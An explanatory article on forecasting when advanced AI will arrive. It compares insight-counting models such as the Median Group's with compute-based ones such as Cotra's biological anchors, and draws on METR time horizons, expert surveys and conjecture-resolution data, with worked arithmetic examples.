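# Forecasting AI breakthroughs from the pace of ideas and from the growth of compute

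## What the two kinds of model measure

A timeline model calculates a date, or a spread of dates, for the arrival of advanced AI. Forecasters estimate how far AI still has to go and how fast it is moving. The date is then "a matter of simple division", as Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at the best-known forecast of the early 2020s.

Some forecasters count ideas, as the Median Group did in its insight-based model, while others measure computing power, as Ajeya Cotra did in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". A review of published forecasts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the median date at 2052 under Cotra's model and later than the year 3000 under the Median Group's.

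That review grouped two targets together. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. A single AGI system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a clinical trial, each as well as a person who does that work. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Systems that automated most scientific research might qualify, even if they were poor at many other jobs. Transformative AI is the target of several compute-based forecasts.

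Small changes in the event being forecast can move the predicted date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large expert survey with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 69 years later, in 2116.

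### Distance and speed

In an idea-based model, the distance is a number of undiscovered insights. An insight is a new idea that lets machines do more without more resources. One example is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1990s design that lets a neural network carry information across a long sequence. The Median Group deliberately separated insights from computing power, according to a passage quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*. More computing power also improves results, but it is expensive and finite, and the group doubted that it could sustain progress by itself.

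The speed is then a number of insights per year. With invented figures, suppose AGI takes 100 insights, researchers already have 60, and they find two a year:

(100 − 60) ÷ 2 = 20 years

In a compute-based model, the distance is a gap in compute, the amount of calculation used. Forecasters count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

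The speed is the yearly growth of compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a fivefold yearly increase since 2020 for the training of frontier language models. Training costs have been rising about 3.5 times a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times more performance each year, which together roughly account for the five. Since this growth multiplies, the division uses logarithms:

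years = log(compute required ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Better methods also bring the target closer, and compute-based forecasters measure this gain in compute too. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The standard example, which *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) also uses, starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 a newer network could match its performance with about 44 times less training compute. The definition is less precise than it looks, because what counts as "a fixed level of performance" may depend on which test the researcher picks.

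Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Suppose a company trains this year's model with 3.6 times more compute than last year's, and better algorithms make each FLOP three times as productive:

3.6 × 3 = 10.8

The company has about 10.8 times as much effective compute, meaning that it would have needed 10.8 times as much computation to get the same result with last year's algorithms. The two factors come from Astral Codex Ten, which gives the total as 10.7, presumably because of rounding.

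Converting physical compute to effective compute has a large effect on forecast dates. Alexander describes the gap in Cotra's forecast as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 22 years, while effective compute growing 10.8-fold a year would close it in about 12.

Both factors are uncertain. Epoch AI's current figure for physical compute is five, which would make the product 15. The algorithmic factor is even less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses at a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, whose essay is the subject of *Что будет после AGI* (2026), estimates that effective compute has grown at least tenfold a year over the past decade.

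Compute-based models treat a new idea as something that speeds up progress, while idea-based models count it as one of the steps needed to reach a breakthrough. In an idea-based model, a bigger data centre brings the breakthrough closer only if it helps someone find the next idea.

Underestimating what AGI requires also tends to distort a compute-based forecast less than an idea-based one. If compute grows 10.8-fold a year, a forecaster who sets the compute requirement ten times too low is wrong by about one year, and one who sets it a thousand times too low is wrong by about three. In an idea-based forecast, the wait doubles if 80 insights are missing instead of 40. A compute-based forecast is therefore much less sensitive to errors in the requirement than to errors in the growth rate, provided that enough compute would produce AGI at all.

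Researchers also directly measure what AI can do. One measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run an AI on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

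METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person; the AI itself usually works several times faster. Its success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

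The 2025 paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend may have sped up since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had already warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

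### What counts as theoretical progress

People who say that AGI requires further theoretical progress can mean different kinds of events. One kind is a new concept, such as the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It lets a model weigh every word in a passage directly against the others, and today's language models build on it. A forecaster who counts insights would include the transformer.

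A measured efficiency gain is the compute an old method needs for some result, divided by the compute a new method needs for the same result. Ho lists an estimate of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests for early reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Such a gain need not come from a new concept. Ho suspects that most recent gains came from better training data, which would not count as a fundamental insight.

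In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy, given enough units. The theorem gives no method for finding the right network and no bound on the compute needed to train it. Compute-based forecasts, by contrast, rely on scaling laws, the regular relationships between training compute and performance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" in *International AI Safety Report*.

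A breakthrough in research is also a different event from the arrival of a capability, because an idea may not become useful until years later, when enough compute exists. Three years passed between the transformer and GPT-3. Ho gives the further examples of training on human ratings of a model's answers and training models to reason. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, but became very important at larger scales.

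Sometimes a capability arrives with hardly any research behind it. Bengio and colleagues describe how language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Practical use can then lag behind the capability. The same report puts this delay at three to five years for medical AI that already diagnoses as well as doctors in research settings, while regulators approve it and hospitals train their staff. Forecasts of the idea, the capability and the economic effect can therefore give three different years and all be right.

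### Four questions that divide forecasters

Forecasters who accept the scheme of distance and speed still disagree about four things:

1. Can anyone measure the remaining distance?
2. Do ideas come steadily or in jumps?
3. Do ideas depend on compute?
4. Does AI that does research end the old trends?

Measuring distance requires a scale with equal steps, such as degrees Celsius. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. A higher test score is evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not show by how much. Compute-based forecasters avoid part of this problem because a FLOP is a fixed unit, but they still have to estimate how many FLOP AGI will take. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* calls this the hard part of the whole exercise.

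Cotra took her answer from biology, while Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) take theirs from current AI systems in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their first milestone is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute this requires. They concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does, and in August 2026 they added two other measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers. Setting a target is harder for idea-based forecasters, because they have no list of the insights still missing.

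The central assumption of the Median Group's model is that insights arrive at a constant rate. Epoch AI notes that the rate could fall if researchers found the easy ideas first, or rise if growing investment speeds up their work.

Compute-based forecasts depend on a smooth trend in algorithmic progress. The best-known critic of this assumption is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who expected a change of paradigm that no efficiency multiplier could capture. Alexander replies that none had come by early 2026. He finds only two kinks in the record, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when models began to use more compute while answering. This is decent evidence that progress has been smooth so far, but it doesn't rule out a future jump. A smooth overall trend can also include large individual advances. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*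 lists a finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some tests.

If ideas depend on compute, the two kinds of model partly measure the same thing. Some methods are useful only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a design might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four at 10²⁵. Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". On this view, a slowdown in chips would also slow the discovery of ideas, and a historical count of insights partly reflects the hardware researchers had.

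Every trend described so far comes mostly from human researchers, but that is changing. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR studied AI research at the company Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

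This is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only one company and uses that company's own version of a capability index, so Lewis's complaint about scales applies. Readers also cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If the acceleration is real and lasts, a forecaster who divides the remaining insights or FLOP by the past decade's pace will get a date that is too late. The size of the error depends on whether AI systems doing research will run short of compute, as human researchers do. Ho expects that they will, and that the shortage will slow the feedback loop without ruling out an explosive speed-up.

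## Forecasting from the pace of ideas

People who forecast from ideas usually believe that AGI depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. They think today's methods have specific gaps that more computing power narrows slowly or not at all. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes several. One is data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A person can often recognise a new fruit after seeing it once, but the essay cites an image model that needs 1,000 photos of bananas to identify them with 91% accuracy.

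Another is hierarchical planning, breaking a distant goal into smaller goals and those into single actions. The essay links this gap to AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar could not learn the game from scratch by trial and error, and first had to imitate 971,000 games between human players. On this view, the human brain proves that a far more efficient way of learning exists, although researchers do not yet know what it is.

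Recent history gives the argument some support. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that in 2024 many people thought ever-larger language models were bringing smaller gains. Progress then picked up because companies began to train models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good results. People who forecast from ideas would say that size alone was no longer enough and a new idea sped progress up again, though a possible reply from the compute side is that the idea arrived about when companies needed it.

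The weak point of the argument is that experts have been poor at saying which abilities need a new idea. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the example of an object on a table that someone pushes. He predicted that no model trained on text would learn that the object moves with the table, not even a "GPT-5000". GPT-4 answered the question correctly within a year. The banana example has aged too, since a model that has already trained on huge amounts of text and images can often pick up a new category from a few examples. (The essay's defenders can fairly reply that no child needs all that earlier training.)

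A forecaster would most like to have a list of the missing ideas. One failed prediction makes it hard to trust anyone's list, though ideas may still be missing. The Median Group therefore started from the ideas researchers had already found.

### The Median Group's model

The Median Group, a research group launched in 2018, published its first model that year. Its members listed major technical insights from the history of AI and who had discovered each one. A user then guessed what percentage of the necessary discoveries researchers had already made, and the model calculated how long the rest would take.

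The group later published a revised version. According to Epoch AI, the list included discoveries that the group judged at least as significant as the LSTM, and it fitted a straight line to those made since 1945. The slope is the number of discoveries per year. Epoch AI's description includes neither the length of the list nor the slope, so the following example uses invented figures.

Suppose researchers have found 200 insights and find 2 more each year. The wait depends on the share of the total that the 200 represent:

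years left = (200 ÷ share found − 200) ÷ 2

| Guessed share found | Insights needed in total | Still missing | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 222 | 22 | 11 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 900 |

The wait depends more on the guess than on the rate. If the group had the rate wrong by a factor of two, every wait in the table would change by the same factor, but lowering the guess from 90% to 10% multiplies the wait by 81. The historical list can't show which guess is right, because 200 past insights are just as compatible with a total of 222 as with 2,000.

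The version that Epoch AI reviewed lets users enter a probability for each possible share instead of a single guess. They can also choose a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail, which economists often use to describe wealth because very large fortunes are rare but not negligible. Applied to the invented example, it gives this chance that AGI needs more than N insights in total:

(200 ÷ N)ᵃ

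The exponent *a* sets how quickly the tail shrinks. If *a* is 1, there is a 50% chance that the total exceeds 400, and the median wait is 100 years. If *a* is 0.2, that chance rises to 87%, so the chance of AGI within a century falls to 13%, and the median wait rises to 3,100 years.

The outputs that Epoch AI reports resemble the second case, with a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The model's median is after the year 3000, mostly because of the tail, where researchers have so far found only a tiny share of what they need. The median is therefore a less confident prediction that AGI is very far off than it sounds. In the invented example with *a* at 0.2, the median share found is about 3%, and a user who found that implausible would have no reason to accept the date.

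When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five quantitative models, they gave the insight model an average weight of 0.03, compared with 0.50 for Cotra's biological anchors. At least two staff members gave the insight model no weight. These weights are subjective, and Epoch AI warns against reading them as exact probabilities.

The guessed share matters less if the rate of discovery rises. If the yearly number of insights starts at 2 and grows by 3% a year, the three waits in the table become about 10, 47 and 113 years. The optimist and the pessimist then disagree by about one century rather than nine. A forecaster could allow for a growing field more directly by counting insights per researcher-year.

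In addition to its work on insights, the Median Group published a rough estimate in 2018 of what it would take to train an AGI with deep reinforcement learning. The estimate depended in part on a guess at how much harder real life is than the board game Go, a quantity nobody could measure.

### What counts as an insight

Whoever draws up the list has to judge where to set the threshold. The LSTM, for example, appeared in 1997, but companies adopted it widely only in the 2010s, so a historian who made the list in 2005 might have left it out.

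The list-maker also has to decide where one insight ends and the next begins. The transformer could be one entry or several, since its inventors combined an existing technique called attention with other design choices. Splitting every insight in two wouldn't change the forecast date, because it would double both the number still missing and the number found each year. But if people split recent work, which they remember in detail, more finely than old work, the rate of discovery will appear to rise and AGI will appear closer.

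The forecast also depends on how far back the list goes. According to *More Insight Timelines*, a short proposal for further lists of this kind, the Median Group's 2018 list goes back to China's Han Dynasty. This is presumably because mathematicians of that period wrote down a method for solving several linear equations at once, which modern computing still uses in a similar form. Early entries add to the number of insights found but don't affect a rate that starts in 1945. If 50 of the 200 insights in the example came before that year, leaving them out would cut the wait at a guessed share of 50% from 100 years to 75.

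Insights also differ in importance. *More Insight Timelines* mentions the need for judgement calls about relative importance, but a plain count leaves these out. A handy training trick counts as much as the idea of learning from examples, provided that both pass the threshold. Weighting the insights would help to describe the past but would not help much to predict the future, because nobody knows how much of the remaining distance the next big idea will cover. Some ideas also make others redundant. The transformer raised the count by one, even though it replaced the LSTM in most language work and arguably made the older idea less necessary.

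Another problem is that an idea's importance to AI may become clear only in hindsight. In 1970 the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described a way to analyse rounding errors in long calculations. The method works backwards from the final result one step at a time, which avoids recalculating the whole chain. Tekniikan museo (2026), Finland's museum of technology, credits it as the foundation of modern backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error. Researchers popularised backpropagation in 1986. Someone listing advances in AI could defend either year, but hardly anyone in 1970 would have included a paper on rounding errors.

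Some of the ideas that AGI needs may therefore already exist in papers on other subjects. If so, a list made today undercounts recent years, and both the rate of discovery and the share of ideas already found are higher than they look. The list could also overcount recent years, because ideas that now seem important may lead nowhere, and a later historian would remove them.

A discovery can matter without improving any machine. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer cannot compute "one or the other, but not both". Tekniikan museo calls the book a key event because it turned attention to deeper networks, while many other accounts blame it for a long loss of interest in neural networks. The proof falls outside the Median Group's definition of an insight, because showing that a design fails does not let a machine do more with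 the same resources. It may still have affected when later advances happened.

### How long open problems stay open

The record is cleaner in mathematics. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians have proposed but not proved, so it usually has a date when it was proposed and, once someone proves or refutes it, a date when it was resolved. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Asya Bergal (2020) reports a study of these dates by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI. Its researchers gathered conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020.

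Many of these conjectures are still open, and leaving them out would make it look as if mathematicians settle conjectures faster than they do. AI Impacts included them by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool from medical statistics. If 50 conjectures are still open at the age of 40 and mathematicians settle one of them at that age, the estimated share of conjectures still open falls by a fiftieth of its value. A conjecture from 1990 that was open in 2020 counts as open up to the age of 30 and then drops out of the calculation, so nobody has to guess when it will be settled.

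The result is a survival curve, which gives the share of conjectures still unresolved at each age. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits it closely:

share still open after *t* years = 2^(−*t*/117)

Half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years, and a quarter after 234. On an exponential curve, age makes no difference. A conjecture that has been open for 200 years has the same chance of falling in the next 20 years as one that somebody posed last week:

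1 − 2^(−20/117) ≈ 11%

Bergal suggests that the curve may help forecasters form a prior (an estimate made before looking at the details of a case) for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones. If AGI required solving one such problem, the chance of solving it within 20 years would be 11% under this prior.

Several problems take longer, even if different teams work on them at the same time. With three independent problems, the chance that all of them have fallen after *t* years is the single chance multiplied by itself three times. Setting it to one half gives the median:

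(1 − 2^(−*t*/117))³ = 0.5, so *t* ≈ 266 years

The chance that all three problems are solved within 20 years is about one in 700. The wait grows more slowly than the number of problems, and the median for ten is about 456 years. In the Median Group's model, by contrast, ten missing insights take more than three times as long as three, because the field finds insights at a fixed rate regardless of how many are missing. A forecaster has to decide whether extra open problems would bring in more researchers or divide the existing ones. The three problems may also not be independent. If one idea solved them all, the median would fall back to 117 years.

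The study relies on conjectures that people remember, and Bergal lists several ways memory could distort the result. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make the half-life too long. Very recent solutions are probably easier to remember than older ones. The last hundred years contain few data points. The fit also leaves out the curve's final point, at 750 years, because the spreadsheet function could not handle a value of zero.

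A more serious doubt is whether problems in AI resemble mathematical conjectures. A mathematician has to prove the exact statement, but an engineer who wants a machine to plan ahead can accept a method that works 95% of the time or find a way around the problem. AI also attracts far more money than most branches of pure mathematics. And AI systems solved well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026, so the half-life describes the speed of human mathematicians. For these reasons, 117 years is probably a pessimistic prior for a problem in AI. It is most useful as a reason to doubt that a missing theory will arrive within a decade just because many clever people want it.

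### How far researchers think they have come

Forecasters can also ask specialists to judge progress directly, without a list of ideas or problems. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, made such a judgment in 2012, just after returning to a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his old field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

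Hanson went on asking experts until 2017, mostly when he met them at conferences and talks. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects the answers, of which these are a selection:

| Subfield | Researcher | Distance covered in 20 years | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Faster |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | None |
| Early human vision processing | Timothy Meese | 5% | Slower |
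| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | None |
| Language | Henry Kautz | 10% | Faster |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | Not given |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | Already past human level | Not given |

The extrapolation divides 20 years by the share covered. An answer of 5% implies 400 years in total, with 380 remaining, and an answer of 10% implies 180 remaining. Hanson concluded that human-level AI (HLAI) was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later calculated a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. Mitchell's answer alone gives the same figure once the 20 years already past and the eight years between 2012 and 2020 are subtracted.

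Hanson tried to avoid hindsight bias by asking about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can draw a field's boundaries around whatever succeeded. This is a better safeguard than the Median Group had for its list, but the poll leaves out any important progress made outside the old fields. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but conceded that a few fast subfields might be enough, or that some of the important ones might not exist yet.

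The extrapolation can go badly wrong. For language, Cardie's answer in 2013 implies human-level ability in about 2093, and Kautz's in 2016 implies about 2196. Both dates look far too late given today's language models. Kautz had noticed that progress was speeding up, but the simple division doesn't account for that.

The poll also conflicted with the dates experts gave when asked directly. Katja Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that these direct forecasts put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, while the answers Hanson collected implied centuries. His small sample may have happened to cover slow fields, or the people he spoke to may have drifted towards his opinion. The direct forecasts could also be wrong, since people tend to be much too optimistic about when their own projects will finish.

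A larger survey in 2016 narrowed the gap. AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers and extrapolated 107 of the answers to a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's poll. The survey's direct question about dates gave the same median, although other ways of asking for a date gave less consistent results.

Experience explains part of the remaining difference. Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight such people implied a median of 142 years, compared with 24 years for the 69 respondents with less than ten years' experience. Newer researchers may overrate the progress they have seen, or most of the progress may have been recent, covering their whole careers but only the last part of a veteran's. Two-thirds of the respondents said that their field had been speeding up,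 which favours the second explanation, though enthusiastic newcomers could give that answer too.

The answers may not share a common scale. Respondents who described their field as machine learning or deep learning in general implied 32 years to human-level ability, while those in narrow fields implied 44. This is odd, because human-level ability across machine learning should include human-level ability in each part of it, and so should take at least as long.

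Grace also suggested that some researchers might see steady exponential growth as normal and report no acceleration. Suppose a researcher says that a field has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, with no acceleration. This could mean that the field moves at a constant speed and needs another 380 years, or that its speed has been doubling every ten years and, if that continues, it needs about 39.

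## Forecasting from the growth of compute

Forecasters can calculate the compute used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the time it ran, then compare the result with earlier runs. They don't have to ask researchers how fast their field is moving. Growth in compute has also been steady. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the past decade, investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year.

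AI has become more capable as compute has grown. Scaling laws have predicted much of the improvement over limited ranges, although Genewein and colleagues also cite cases where simple laws break down. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report, points out that ideas have often become practical only after hardware improved, in many cases decades later.

If the pattern holds, forecasters can roughly estimate when an idea will start to work from when the compute it needs will become affordable. The record is weaker evidence that compute is all that's missing, because historians can list ideas that needed better hardware but not the ideas that the hardware of the time could have run if someone had thought of them.

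### From the brain's speed to the cost of training

The earliest compute-based forecasts compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, because computer vision programs already did some of the same work, such as detecting edges and movement. He estimated how much computation a program would need to match the retina, then scaled that up to about 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030.

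The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ operations a second, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in the early 2020s and machines to match human intelligence by 2029, once researchers had learned enough about the brain to write the software. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, also relied on hardware trends and gave 2028 as his average estimate.

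Comparing the speeds of computers and the brain can show when a computer could run a brain-sized AI, but it leaves out the far greater amount of computation needed to produce one. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the future of training compute, an A100 chip performs 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Three or four A100s would therefore match the brain's speed, yet OpenAI used about 24,000 of them to train GPT-4 in 2022.

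### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a company could afford to train a transformative model. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and released the report as a draft. She described the estimates as "very much in flux" in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*.

Her first step was to estimate how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. She used six anchors, which are reference quantities from biology, and gave each a weight for how likely it was to be the right guide:

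| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person's growth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
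| Long horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than evolution did | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts with the computation a brain does in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, mainly because AI needs far more experience than a person. GPT-3, for instance, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.

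For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time since the first neurons evolved, with nervous systems as simple as a nematode worm's. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP a second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Cotra thought this was probably more than anyone would need. AlphaStar's whole training run took 10²³ FLOP, less than evolution performed in one second, but it produced a system far better at StarCraft than the first jellyfish were.

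The three horizon anchors carry 65% of the weight. They share a formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. Cotra set *F* at 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for human engineers designing less efficient networks than evolution did.

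*D* is the number of examples the model has to learn from. It depends on the network's number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A network of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of connections in a brain. From experiments on smaller networks, Cotra estimated that *D* grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, which gives a median of about 22 trillion examples.

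*H* is the effective horizon, or how many subjective seconds must pass before anyone can tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. At 32 seconds, the formula gives:

10¹⁶ × 32 × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. The horizon is short if a model learns most of what it needs by predicting the next word. If it has to practise mastering new skills over months, each attempt provides only one training example, so training takes millions of times more compute.

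She had some evidence for the lower end. A match of Dota, a team battle game, takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's bot learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. Its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy. It is much less clear whether they could do so in scientific research.

The genome anchor keeps the year-long horizons but cuts the number of parameters to 750 million, one for each byte of information in human DNA. Cotra was sceptical, partly because a mouse has a genome of about the same size. By this reasoning, $2.25 million should have been enough to train a model that could learn new video games within about an hour, but nobody had done so.

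She also ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements between that and 10²⁷. Companies could already afford training runs in much of that range, so if that much compute were enough, somebody would probably have built a transformative model already. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

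The weights are judgements, and the forecast depends heavily on them. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a forum post, tries several alternatives. One version doubles the weight on short horizons to 40% and assumes that the model needs a tenth of the brain's computation per second instead of ten times the brain's. These changes move the median date from about 2052 to about 2032.

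### When the compute becomes affordable

The second half of the model projects how much compute the most expensive training run could use each year. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by a factor of a million. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest run doubles every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

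The cap on spending is based on the cost of megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a forum post that compares her inputs with other forecasts, objects that the analogy with megaprojects assumes companies can clearly see the reward for building a transformative model. It also says her starting figure of $1 billion for 2025 is too high.

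Cotra based her estimate of the gains from better algorithms mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved about every 16 months. That trend rests on six networks, according to her account, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, with halving times of about two to three and a half years, because researchers can't tune their methods to a model nobody has built, as they can to a narrow test. That rate later proved much too slow. She also capped the total gain at a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and 1,000 for the genome anchor.

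A simplified calculation for the genome anchor shows how the parts fit together. It starts from Cotra's figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, and assumes a largest economy of $21 trillion in that year that grows by 3% annually. The compute required halves every three years:

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP available | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10³² |
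| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |

The compute available overtakes the compute required in about 2043. By 2050, spending has reached its cap, without which the budget would be nearly $6 trillion, and the algorithmic gains have reached their limit. After that, only cheaper hardware and economic growth bring the remaining anchors closer, so the model's probabilities rise slowly in the second half of the century.

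The full model gives each anchor a spread of possible compute requirements instead of one number. For every year, it calculates the share of each spread that the available compute would cover, multiplies that share by the anchor's weight and adds up the results. Epoch AI reports a probability of transformative AI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. The probability can't pass 90% this century, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100 if none of the anchors was right.

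### Cotra's revision in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that she no longer thought it required a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon work out how to automate the rest.

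This change also favoured shorter horizons. Models can learn from huge amounts of existing code, and a computer can quickly check whether new code runs. A model might therefore speed up AI research without first being able to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, the ability that had led her to favour longer horizons. She gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough, with a horizon of about one second.

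Cotra's other reasons concerned trends in computing and AI. In 2020, a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had estimated. She also thought that profitable AI would attract more research money, which would speed up progress in hardware and algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 model represents this feedback with equations. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters expected.

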